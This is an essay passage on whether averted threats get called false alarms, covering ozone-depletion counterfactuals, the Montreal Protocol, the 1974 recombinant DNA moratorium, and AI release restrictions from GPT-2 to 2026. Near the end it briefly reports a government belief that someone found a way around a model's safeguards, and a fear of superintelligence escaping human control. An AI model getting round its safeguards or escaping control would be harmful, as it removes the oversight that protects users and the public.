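To build a world-avoided model, researchers start with a computer model of the atmosphere that calculates chemical reactions, sunlight and winds. They check that it reproduces measured ozone levels. Then they run it again with one change, letting emissions grow as though no government had restricted them. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the restrictions.

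Newman and colleagues published the best-known example, *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, in 2009. They assumed that CFC production grew by 3% a year. In their simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Severe polar losses lasted all year rather than only in spring. In the 2050s, the air high above the tropics became cold enough for the reactions that destroy ozone over Antarctica, and ozone in the lower part of the layer there almost disappeared within about five years. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that burns skin had more than doubled at the latitudes of Europe and the United States.

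Forecasts to 2065 are easy to doubt, so *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield et al., 2015) examined what the treaty had achieved by 2013. Its model used the weather that had actually occurred and changed only the chemicals. The model showed that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and ozone loss over the northern middle latitudes would have more than doubled, to about 15%. In the unusually cold Arctic winter of 2011, a deep ozone hole would have opened there too, much closer to where people live.

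Ultraviolet light stunts plants, and stunted plants take in less carbon dioxide. In *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that without the protocol, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century, which would have warmed the planet by an extra 0.5 to 1.0°C. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and in the same simulations they added about 1.7°C more.

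Estimates become less certain the further they get from the chemistry. Young and colleagues had to assume how badly ultraviolet light would harm plants worldwide at levels no forest has experienced, and that assumption accounts for most of the width of their range. The estimates of ozone loss are much more certain.

### Why these estimates are better than any for Y2K

The threat to the ozone layer was easier to assess than the threat from faults in old computer programs, if only because a chlorine atom behaves the same way everywhere in the stratosphere and chemists can measure in a laboratory how fast it reacts. Each old program could go wrong in its own way, so finding a fault in one did little to help predict faults in others.

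The damage to the ozone layer could also be measured. The hole opened while emissions were rising and has reopened every spring since, observed by ground stations and satellites. Researchers can therefore detect a model that gets the chemistry wrong, because it will fail to reproduce the hole. Y2K left only a few misdated invoices and double-charged customers from which to guess what a bank would have suffered without the fixes.

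Later observations also reflect the phase-out. In 2025, Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues published *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, which tested whether ozone was returning at the heights and in the months expected from falling chlorine. Natural swings in the weather would leave a different pattern. They found that by 2018 the match was close enough to rule out natural variation with 95% confidence. Such evidence is missing when people claim to have prevented a threat but nobody has measured it receding.

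The counterfactual is weakest in its assumptions about human behaviour. It has production growing 3% a year, so that factories in 2065 would be making ten times as much of these chemicals as in 1987. It is hard to believe that governments would have allowed that while people in Chicago got sunburned in minutes. Without the Montreal Protocol, there would surely have been national bans, boycotts or a later treaty. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

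The 2009 simulation is a good estimate of how dangerous ozone depletion would have become if nobody had ever acted, and that danger makes it an averted threat rather than a false alarm. But the simulation doesn't reliably show how much credit this particular treaty deserves. Chipperfield and colleagues come closer to estimating that, since it is quite plausible that without a treaty in 1987, countries would still have been arguing about one for some years afterwards.

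### Who thinks it was a false alarm

In July 2022, the American conservative commentator Matt Walsh asked his Twitter followers whether they remembered being told for years to panic about the ozone hole, until everyone "suddenly just stopped talking about it." The journalist Derek Thompson replied that scientists had discovered the harm, countries had believed them and signed the Montreal Protocol, and CFC use had fallen by 99.7% (Bossinakis, 2022, *Skeptic Gets Demolished For Asking Why The World 'Suddenly' Stopped Caring*).

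Thompson was right about the substance, although "countries believed them" leaves out thirteen years. Molina and Rowland faced resistance from industry, as Silva recounts in an article on the history of the discovery. Walsh was also right that people had mostly stopped talking about the ozone layer, but he was wrong to treat that silence as a sign that the danger had been invented.

The ozone case doesn't quite fit the preparedness paradox, because nobody can see the ozone layer and so hardly anyone could have noticed that the harm was receding. People could notice only that the problem had left the news. Journalists stop covering problems that officials have under control, but they also stop covering scares that come to nothing, so a reader who relies on headlines can't tell which has happened.

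Others go further than Walsh, or in a different direction. Black Dot Research's *Ozone depletion is a hoax?* rebuts the view of a commentator named Milloy that ozone depletion should be of no concern. That view recasts the threat as a false alarm. Logically Facts' *No, the hole in the ozone layer has not repaired itself* deals with a rumour that the hole was real but closed naturally. People who believe the rumour accept that there was a threat, and they could consistently think that scientists were right to worry.

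A few prominent examples don't show how common it is to call the ozone threat a false alarm. The little polling that exists suggests the opposite tendency, to blame the ozone hole for too much. In a 2010 survey by Anthony Leiserowitz, Nicholas Smith and Jennifer Marlon of Yale, *Americans' Knowledge of Climate Change*, large majorities wrongly thought that the ozone hole contributed to global warming. Science Feedback's *Greenhouse gases cause global warming by trapping infra-red radiations* still describes this idea as a common misconception.

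Someone who blames the ozone hole for a warming planet presumably thinks it is still doing damage, and perhaps getting worse. They have not decided that the warning was a false alarm because nothing bad happened, since they don't know that the harm was averted. If this view is typical, the public's usual error about ozone is not knowing that the treaty worked. That error doesn't help the treaty's reputation, but it doesn't discredit the people who gave the warning either. The survey is old and did not ask directly whether the hole was growing or shrinking, so this is a guess, though it is better supported than the idea that most people agree with Walsh.

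### Why the treaty kept its support

The simplest explanation is that the Montreal Protocol required little sacrifice and promised large benefits, so governments didn't need much public enthusiasm to support it. Electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs found that soapy water, or no cleaning at all, was often enough. Refrigerator makers switched to other gases, and most of their customers never noticed. An analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Cass Sunstein discusses in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), put the American costs at $21 billion and the benefits, mainly lives saved from skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been around $1.4 trillion.

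Industry came to support regulation for similar reasons. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation in the 1970s, but by the mid-1980s it expected American rules sooner or later and preferred ones that also bound its foreign competitors. It could also make the substitutes, which sold for more. Once DuPont and others had closed their CFC plants and built plants for the substitutes, they stood to lose money if anyone lifted the ban, so they had a reason to defend the treaty whatever the public thought of it.

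Two episodes suggest how much the low cost mattered. The first serious attempt to undo the ban in the United States came in 1995, when the hole was close to its largest and opponents could not cite a lack of harm as evidence of a false alarm. But the price of coolant for car air conditioners had risen sharply ahead of the 1996 deadline. Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, sponsored a bill to repeal the American restrictions, and Arizona passed a law purporting to let its residents make CFCs. At a House hearing that September, witnesses disputed whether CFCs were to blame. Three weeks later, Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for showing how CFCs threaten the ozone layer. The repeal failed, and the issue went away once people had replaced their old cars.

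The other episode concerns methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying gas that farmers pumped into soil to kill pests. Rich countries agreed to stop most uses by 2005, but strawberry and tomato growers said they had no affordable substitute. When the deadline came, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991, and some Californian strawberry growers went on using the gas until 2016. The treaty, the ozone hole and the scientific reports were the same as for CFCs. Only the cost of giving up the gas was different, and that cost weakened support for the phase-out.

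Rich countries had to make the treaty affordable for poorer ones. China and India stayed out until the London meeting of 1990 created the Multilateral Fund, which pays to convert factories. The threat of losing trade also helped, because members could not trade CFCs with countries that refused to join. The fund still matters to these governments. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, negotiators argued into the early hours of Saturday before settling on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Nearly half of the new package is money left unspent from earlier years, so the drop may reflect slow spending as much as waning interest.

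The contribution of the scheduled scientific assessments is harder to judge. The treaty requires one at least every four years, so governments regularly hear from a large panel of scientists whether or not ozone is in the news. This probably mattered most around 1990, when reports that ozone was thinning over populated countries as well as Antarctica helped persuade governments to go from halving CFCs to banning them. That is evidence that the science sustained support and even increased it, but the news was getting worse at the time. The assessments have had to sustain support despite good news only since about 2000, by which time rich countries had already given up CFCs. The methyl bromide exemptions suggest that the assessments could not have sustained support alone against a determined industry.

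The ozone layer is therefore a less impressive victory over the preparedness paradox than it first appears. Support for protecting it survived, but people had little reason to call the threat a false alarm, because the hole came back every year and few of them were paying enough to resent the expense.

### Catching the cheats

Substitutes that are cheap for a country as a whole may still be expensive for some of its factories. Governments had reported no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, since 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that its concentration in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, and the increase seemed to come from new production.

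The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam makers in China who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese authorities raided workshops and tightened inspections. By 2019, global emissions had fallen to roughly their level before the rise.

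The episode shows why detection helps sustain support for a restriction. Governments accept a restriction more readily if they believe others are complying, and without the measurements they would have had only official reports of zero production. The episode also shows the limits of monitoring. The cheating went on for about five years before anyone announced it, and scientists could trace part of it only because stations happened to be downwind. Nobody has firmly established where the rest came from.

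A similar discrepancy is unresolved today. More HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the treaty now covers, is reaching the atmosphere than countries report. Yet the network that detects such discrepancies is shrinking. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. At Kigali, governments discussed new stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on how countries would host them. They also postponed a decision on illegal trade.

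The Ozone Secretariat says governments agreed that the stations were important but got stuck on operational arrangements, so this may not be a case of success breeding complacency. Still, monitoring is the part of the treaty that costs money every year and earns no company a profit. If governments come to see the ozone layer as a solved problem, the stations are likely to lose their funding long before anyone proposes bringing back CFCs.

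## The recombinant DNA moratorium: a research pause after which no harm appeared

Y2K and ozone depletion were dangers from technology already in wide use. In 1974, biologists did something closer to an AI pause when they stopped some of their own experiments before anyone knew whether the results would be dangerous. No harm appeared during or after the halt, and its leading advocates came to agree that most of the experiments had been safe.

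### What the biologists stopped

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1974 they could join a toad gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another, and let the bacteria multiply the gene.

The worry began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning in 1971. His laboratory was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether the bacterium *E. coli* would copy the virus's DNA. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object to putting tumour-virus genes into a microbe that lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed that part of the work. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by Fredrickson (1991), who ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for most of the controversy.

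SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and by 1973 the available information on several million recipients showed no change in their cancer rates. But nobody knew what the virus's genes would do inside a gut bacterium, and that year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the technique for joining DNA simple enough for many laboratories to use.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside cells. The eleven signatories, who included James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, described the danger as a "potential rather than demonstrated risk." They also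 asked the NIH to oversee experiments to measure it. Nobody could enforce the moratorium, yet scientists universally observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. The final statement passed by a show of hands, with four or five people opposed, including Watson and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate.

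*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out a plan that matched containment to the estimated risk. There were four levels, ranging from the lowest, where researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, to the highest, where they would work behind airlocks and shower on the way out. Riskier experiments also required biological containment, meaning bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The plan continued to rule out a few kinds of work, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

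The NIH adopted the plan as interim rules the day after the conference, ending a complete halt of about seven months, and issued full guidelines in June 1976. Some researchers were delayed much longer. Watson says in *Dangers in the lab?*, an interview recorded in 2008 and 2009, that four years passed before they could work on cancer viruses. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard flew to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, in England, to clone the human insulin gene, but rat DNA had contaminated their samples and they cloned the rat gene instead.

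### What changed their minds

Nobody was doing the experiments during the seven-month moratorium, so the absence of harm was no evidence that they were safe. The first few years afterward provided only slightly better evidence. In February 1978, Berg drafted a revision of the 1974 letter, noting that more than 250 studies had produced "no indication of harm to humans or the environment," according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). But if each of 250 studies had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing visible harm, there would still have been a 78% chance of seeing none. Many of the studies had also taken place under containment, which should have reduced the risk further.

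Berg never published the draft, but by then biologists had much better reasons to relax. Some concerned K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most of them used. Researchers had grown it in laboratories since the 1920s, and it had become poorly suited to life in the gut. Two British bacteriologists had presented evidence at Asilomar that it was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson says that the debate moved too fast for people to consider such findings properly, and that experts dismissed the idea that K-12 could become a dangerous germ only in 1977, at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to survive the stomach, settle in the gut, resist the body's defences and spread to other people, and one added gene is very unlikely to provide all of these abilities.

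The Falmouth review was about whether K-12 could become an epidemic germ. It did not settle whether K-12 could pass a harmful gene to a hardier strain, and some participants complained that reports of the meeting had overlooked this. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argues that scientists anxious to avoid legislation narrowed the question to one they could answer reassuringly. The scientists did want to avoid legislation, but that doesn't make their answer about K-12 wrong.

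In 1974, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, answered the call for a moratorium with a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. He then spent much of the next two years weakening a strain of E. coli K-12 so that it needed nutrients the gut doesn't supply and died when exposed to bile. While doing this work, he found K-12 harder to make dangerous than he had feared. In 1977 he wrote to the NIH that putting foreign DNA into such strains posed no danger to people, apart from a few special cases. His change of mind is hard to attribute to impatience, because he had pledged in 1974 to stop his own experiments.

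Basic research also eased fears about recombinant DNA. In 1977, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions, which a cell has to edit out before it can use the gene. Bacteria can't do this editing, so a random piece of animal DNA in *E. coli* would seldom produce a working protein. Evidence also accumulated that genes sometimes move between species in nature, which made moving them in the laboratory seem less unnatural.

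### Trying to infect mice on purpose

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH tested the feared event directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. A minute dose is enough to infect a mouse, so mice were very sensitive detectors. In a maximum-containment laboratory, the team inserted the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid and grew it in *E. coli*. They gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or by injection, and checked the animals for antibodies that would reveal an infection.

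The results appeared in *Science* in March 1979. Neither the bacteria nor purified plasmids carrying the viral DNA infected any of the mice. But when the researchers cut the viral DNA free from the plasmid and injected it, mice caught polyoma. This check showed that the cloned DNA could still cause disease, so damage from cloning did not explain why the other mice had stayed healthy.

The team also packed the viral DNA into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. When injected, phages carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end infected some mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* later that year that the experiments had not covered all the risks. They had a point, since this was a new, if inefficient, way to catch a virus. But injecting a mouse with phages is very different from a technician swallowing a few bacteria,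 and even when injected, the cloned DNA was much less dangerous than the ordinary virus that researchers already handled.

A smaller experiment on plants had a similar result. In *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli*, Szeto, Hamer and colleagues (1977) copied the virus's DNA in bacteria and found that the resulting plasmid did not infect test plants.

The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, before the polyoma results were in print, so those results confirmed a change of mind already under way. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. From then on the absence of accidents became more informative, because researchers were doing far more experiments with far less protection. In *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), Berg and Maxine Singer, another Asilomar organiser, count "literally millions"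 of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Even a risk of 1 in 100,000 per experiment would have led to about ten incidents per million. A slow harm, such as a few extra cancers among laboratory workers, would be harder to spot.

### Watson against Berg

Watson turned against the moratorium before the research had any record of safety. At Asilomar, seven months after signing the letter, he called for ending the halt without imposing the detailed restrictions that a working group had proposed. Singer immediately asked him what had changed, a reasonable question because the decisive evidence was still years away. At a 1973 meeting on laboratory hazards, a colleague had suggested that progress against cancer might be worth five or ten deaths, and Watson had replied that he couldn't accept them so easily.

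By 1977 Watson was calling the affair a "tactical mistake" and the moratorium a "silly emotional response," and in the subtitle of *Recombinant DNA Research* (Watson, 1977) he called the danger an "Imaginary Monster." One of his two main reasons was that nobody should regulate a risk without a numerical estimate of it, especially when the benefits are plain. He put it more bluntly in a public conversation at Caltech in 2003 with David Baltimore, who had also signed the letter. "You don't have traffic lights until there's an accident," he said, according to an account in Caltech's magazine, *Engineering & Science*.

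That rule works for traffic because one crash doesn't endanger the whole town, but it would be dangerous to apply it to a germ that might spread before anyone noticed. Watson was right about K-12, but he could not have shown it in 1975. If people can't estimate a risk, they can't call it small, and the signatories wanted time to find out how large it was.

He also gave a better reason, recalling Lederberg's warning at Asilomar that if scientists regulated the work, people would conclude it was dangerous, "and boy, he was right." In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, talked of Frankenstein, and the city council halted some research for three months. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the field. David Baltimore conceded in 2003 that people had overreacted.

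Berg and Singer draw the opposite lesson, arguing that scientists' openness led to a public discussion that ended in support for a measured approach. Congress passed no restrictive law, and officials could loosen the guidelines as evidence came in, which is much harder to do with a statute. Baltimore told Distillations that the scientists involved had all come to believe that doing nothing would have turned out much worse.

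This is another claim about what would have happened otherwise, and it has the same weakness as the claim that precautions explain every quiet outcome. The threat of legislation came after the warning, and scientists lobbied hard against the bills, so their defeat is hardly a clear benefit of the warning. But Watson assumes that the public would have stayed calm if the biologists had kept quiet. Several biologists were already alarmed in 1973, journalists were writing about it, and a laboratory accident after a cover-up would have done far more damage than the Cambridge hearings. Berg's version seems somewhat more plausible, but neither side measured public trust, and the case that the guidelines were flexible is much stronger than the case that they saved the field.

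### Whether the advocates lost their reputations

The scientists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA did not lose standing in their field. Baltimore won a Nobel Prize eight months after Asilomar and later became president of Caltech. Singer became president of the Carnegie Institution. Berg won his Nobel in October 1980, when the NIH had already dropped most of the restrictions. These honours are weak evidence, though, because institutions gave them mainly for scientific work, not for raising the alarm. Watson's standing didn't suffer from his attacks on the moratorium either.

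A better test is whether people listened when the same scientists gave another warning. In 2015 Berg and Baltimore joined a group urging scientists not to use gene editing to alter human embryos for reproduction. Other researchers took the call seriously, and Baltimore chaired an international summit on the subject that December. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) described Asilomar as now seen as responsible action by scientists. Their largely false alarm forty years earlier had evidently not disqualified them. But they had no power to enforce their advice, and in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies.

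Discussions around the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 were also mostly respectful. Luis Campos, a historian who organised an anniversary summit at Asilomar, told Distillations that scientists had good reason to keep looking back to 1975. People who attend an anniversary are more likely than others to admire what it commemorates, so this is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. But much of the recent criticism is nearly the opposite of Watson's. Critics complain that the scientists of 1975 kept too much control and left ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. A group called Science for the People had made a similar complaint in an open letter to the conference.

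Berg's view of the episode improved with time. In a 1977 television interview, during the political fight, he would not say whether he would do it again. As the years passed without an accident, he became proud of Asilomar. The preparedness paradox would predict the opposite, that a long quiet period makes such a warning embarrassing.

The wording of the advocates' warning probably protected them. They had said that they did not know how dangerous the experiments were, and had asked for research to find out. The Asilomar statement said that many of the hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect." When that happened, it did not contradict anything they had written, whereas someone who had predicted an epidemic by 1980 would have found it much harder to recover. The advocates had also suspended their own research, and several of them were among the first to say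 that the rules had become too strict.

### A false alarm that experiments could expose

Berg and Singer concede that the people who saw no risk in the new organisms were right, in the overwhelming judgement of later scientists. The moratorium prevented no known disaster, so it would be a mistake to defend it as having averted a threat. Calling most of the alarm false is accurate here, not an example of the preparedness paradox.

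A few of the original fears were reasonable. Scientists still need special approval to clone genes for the most potent toxins, or to make a dangerous microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to treat it. In 2001, Australian researchers who had been trying to make a contraceptive for pest control reported that adding a single mouse gene to mousepox virus had produced a strain that killed even some vaccinated mice.

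Fredrickson insists that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later lack of harm. He is right about the decision. The people who made it did not know the outcome, so judging it by the result would be outcome bias. But the lack of harm is good evidence about the threat, and it would be strange to ignore it when deciding how to treat the next technology.

Biologists could discover that they had been wrong because the danger they feared would have appeared on a small scale. If bacteria could give an animal a viral infection, tests on a few cages of mice would reveal it, and the laboratory could contain the infection. The polyoma experiment joined tumour-virus DNA to a plasmid, which the 1974 letter had asked everyone to put off. Fredrickson observes that the answers would have to come from the suspect experiments themselves. If nobody had ever relaxed the moratorium, even for safety tests, the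 uncertainty that prompted it would have remained.

A later pause in biology did not settle whether the paused research was too dangerous. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, those that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more deadly in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and reviewed proposals case by case instead. Three years without a laboratory-made pandemic could not settle the question, because even critics of the work expected such an accident to be rare. No experiment could safely settle it either, since the only sure way to learn whether an altered virus spreads among people is to expose people to it. Scientists went on arguing, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

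## AI warnings that have already been called false alarms

Nobody has yet paused AI development in general, but developers and the US government have held back particular systems. In 2023, hundreds of technologists called for a longer halt, which never happened. No catastrophe followed in any of these cases, and critics have called every one of the warnings overblown. The cases need to be treated separately because people acted on some of the warnings and ignored others.

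### GPT-2: a warning followed by restraint

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It released a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment, adding that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today."

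OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after announcing it. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far," though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

Some AI researchers had dismissed OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated the model, argued that withholding it mainly slowed work on countermeasures, because GPT-2 was one of the best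 tools for detecting its own text.

Later accounts have exaggerated OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. Such exaggeration makes the uneventful outcome look more embarrassing than it was.

Withholding GPT-2 probably prevented little. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August 2019 OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the model. From November anyone could download OpenAI's original, so the precaution can't explain why no wave of fake news followed. A staged release is easier to judge than a Y2K repair because the public is eventually exposed to the supposed danger. The warning about GPT-2 itself was mostly a false alarm.

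OpenAI also warned about later systems, writing in August 2019 that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time," and that warning has held up better. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, now counts cybercrime and misinformation, which were both on OpenAI's list of fears, among the immediate problems of language models (Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*).

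### The 2023 letter: a warning nobody heeded

In March 2023, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others signed an open letter urging every AI laboratory to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The leading companies carried on, and within a few years they were selling far more capable systems.

The signatories wrote that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity," as quoted in Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*. They did not predict a catastrophe by any date, so critics can't point to a failed forecast. But their request did imply that going past GPT-4 without a pause was too risky, and developers went far past it without disaster. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, later told a conference panel that safety advocates had a "crying wolf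 problem," because new systems kept coming out and the world did not end.

He has a point, since nobody can say that a pause produced the calm. How much the calm should lower someone's estimate of the threat depends on how soon they expected trouble. Suppose someone thought in 2023 that there was a 50% chance the threat was real, and that a real threat had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of 2026. By the formula used earlier for quiet outcomes, their 50% should now be 47%. If they had thought a real threat had a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, it should be 29%. Both figures ignore the safety testing that companies did in the meantime, which would make the drops smaller. The quiet years therefore count seriously against the views of people who expected disaster soon, but hardly at all against those of people who were worried about AI much more capable than GPT-4.

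Reason's article, published within weeks of the letter, recognised that difference. It noted that some of the fear concerned a superintelligence that might escape human control, and that GPT-4 "is not that." Its main complaint was about the policy, and would be just as strong if the danger were real. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good, and the article objected that this would take nearly perfect foresight.

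### The restrictions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It let only selected organisations use the model, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). More restrictions followed in June. The dates below come mainly from the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

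| Model | Who restricted it | What the restriction was | How it eased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | From April, selected organisations only, for defensive work | On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a newer model with safeguards, to the public |
| Fable 5 | US government | On June 12, a ban on foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to cut off everyone | Public access returned on July 1 |
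| Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards | US government | The same ban | On June 26, selected US companies and agencies regained access |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | From June 26, a small group of partners only | The government had cleared it for wide release by July 10 |

Anthropic had much better evidence in April than OpenAI had in 2019. The Decoder describes a flaw that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that let an attacker crash any machine running it. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model produced two in several hundred attempts.

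Marcus soon objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the testers had switched off a protection that real attackers would face, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. On May 20, 2026, Reuters reported in *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* that the early fears were "looking overstated."

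A quiet month was poor evidence for that verdict, because Anthropic was still keeping Mythos away from attackers. The security specialists had a better argument, that access to such a model would not immediately enable hacking operations (Carrier Management, 2026). This is a claim about how attacks work, so it could be right whether or not Anthropic had restricted Mythos.

By June, about 150 organisations with access to Mythos had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot. Like the faults that programmers found before 2000, these flaws show that there was something to repair, which is evidence against calling Mythos a false alarm. They don't establish that a disaster was averted, because we don't know how many of the flaws criminals would have found or what damage would have followed.

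*The Drill*, an essay written during this lull, accepts that the fear was overdone but warns readers: "Don't mistake the absence of a disaster for the presence of a defence." It also regrets that a planned executive order on government review of new models was dropped. That complaint was soon out of date, because in June the administration signed an order setting up nominally voluntary reviews, as Semafor reports. It then went much further with Fable 5. Officials were evidently still willing to act on a new alarm after press reports that the previous one had been overstated.

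The June alarm was different, and this time the developer called it unfounded. The government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had turned up only a few minor flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

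Anthropic nevertheless built a system to detect and block such attempts, and the government lifted the ban after 18 days. The calm since then doesn't show who was right, because the technique may never have been dangerous, or the new system may have stopped people from using it.

Commentators mostly criticised the process. Chatham House called the government's approach volatile, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a scramble that some experts thought officials could have avoided. Neither criticism was a claim that lifting the ban proved the models harmless.

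### "The new Y2K"

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance at about 10% within ten years. Many critics responded with examples from history.

The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares the 10% with a century of confident predictions of disaster. In 1979, for instance, the scholar Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving "ineluctably towards a third world war." Reason's list includes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls AI the latest in a series of panics that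 all proved wrong.

This record is a good reason to start from a low probability when an eminent person predicts the end of the world. But the lists contain only failed predictions, so they leave out the chemists who warned about CFCs and the epidemiologists who said before 2020 that a serious pandemic was coming.

The failures also differ from one another. Ehrlich wrote that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs," so he can't defend his forecast by saying that better harvests prevented the starvation. Russell gave odds on a nuclear war, and the superpowers then set up a hotline, signed arms treaties and came through several near misses. His odds may have been far too gloomy, but the lack of a war doesn't show that he was wrong to worry.

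Hubinger's forecast is even harder to refute. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade implies a 90% chance of survival, so even ten quiet years would count only slightly against the estimate. This is a fair defence against ridicule, but also a good reason for critics to ask for predictions they can check sooner.

Others compare the fear of AI to Y2K. *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (Strom, 2026) made the comparison in September, and *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) made it in November, under a subheading that calls on the nation to modernise "but safely." *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* (Willies, 2026) gives the most defensible version. Willies grants that the computer bug was real but says that fear of it set off a spending frenzy, and that corporations are now repeating it with AI on a larger scale.

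Programmers repaired the important systems before January 2000, so comparing AI to Y2K doesn't show that warnings about AI are false alarms. If AI resembles Y2K, somebody has to make the repairs before everyone relaxes. Those repairs will be harder, because programmers in 1999 knew how to fix a two-digit date, whereas researchers don't agree on how to make an AI far more capable than people behave as intended.

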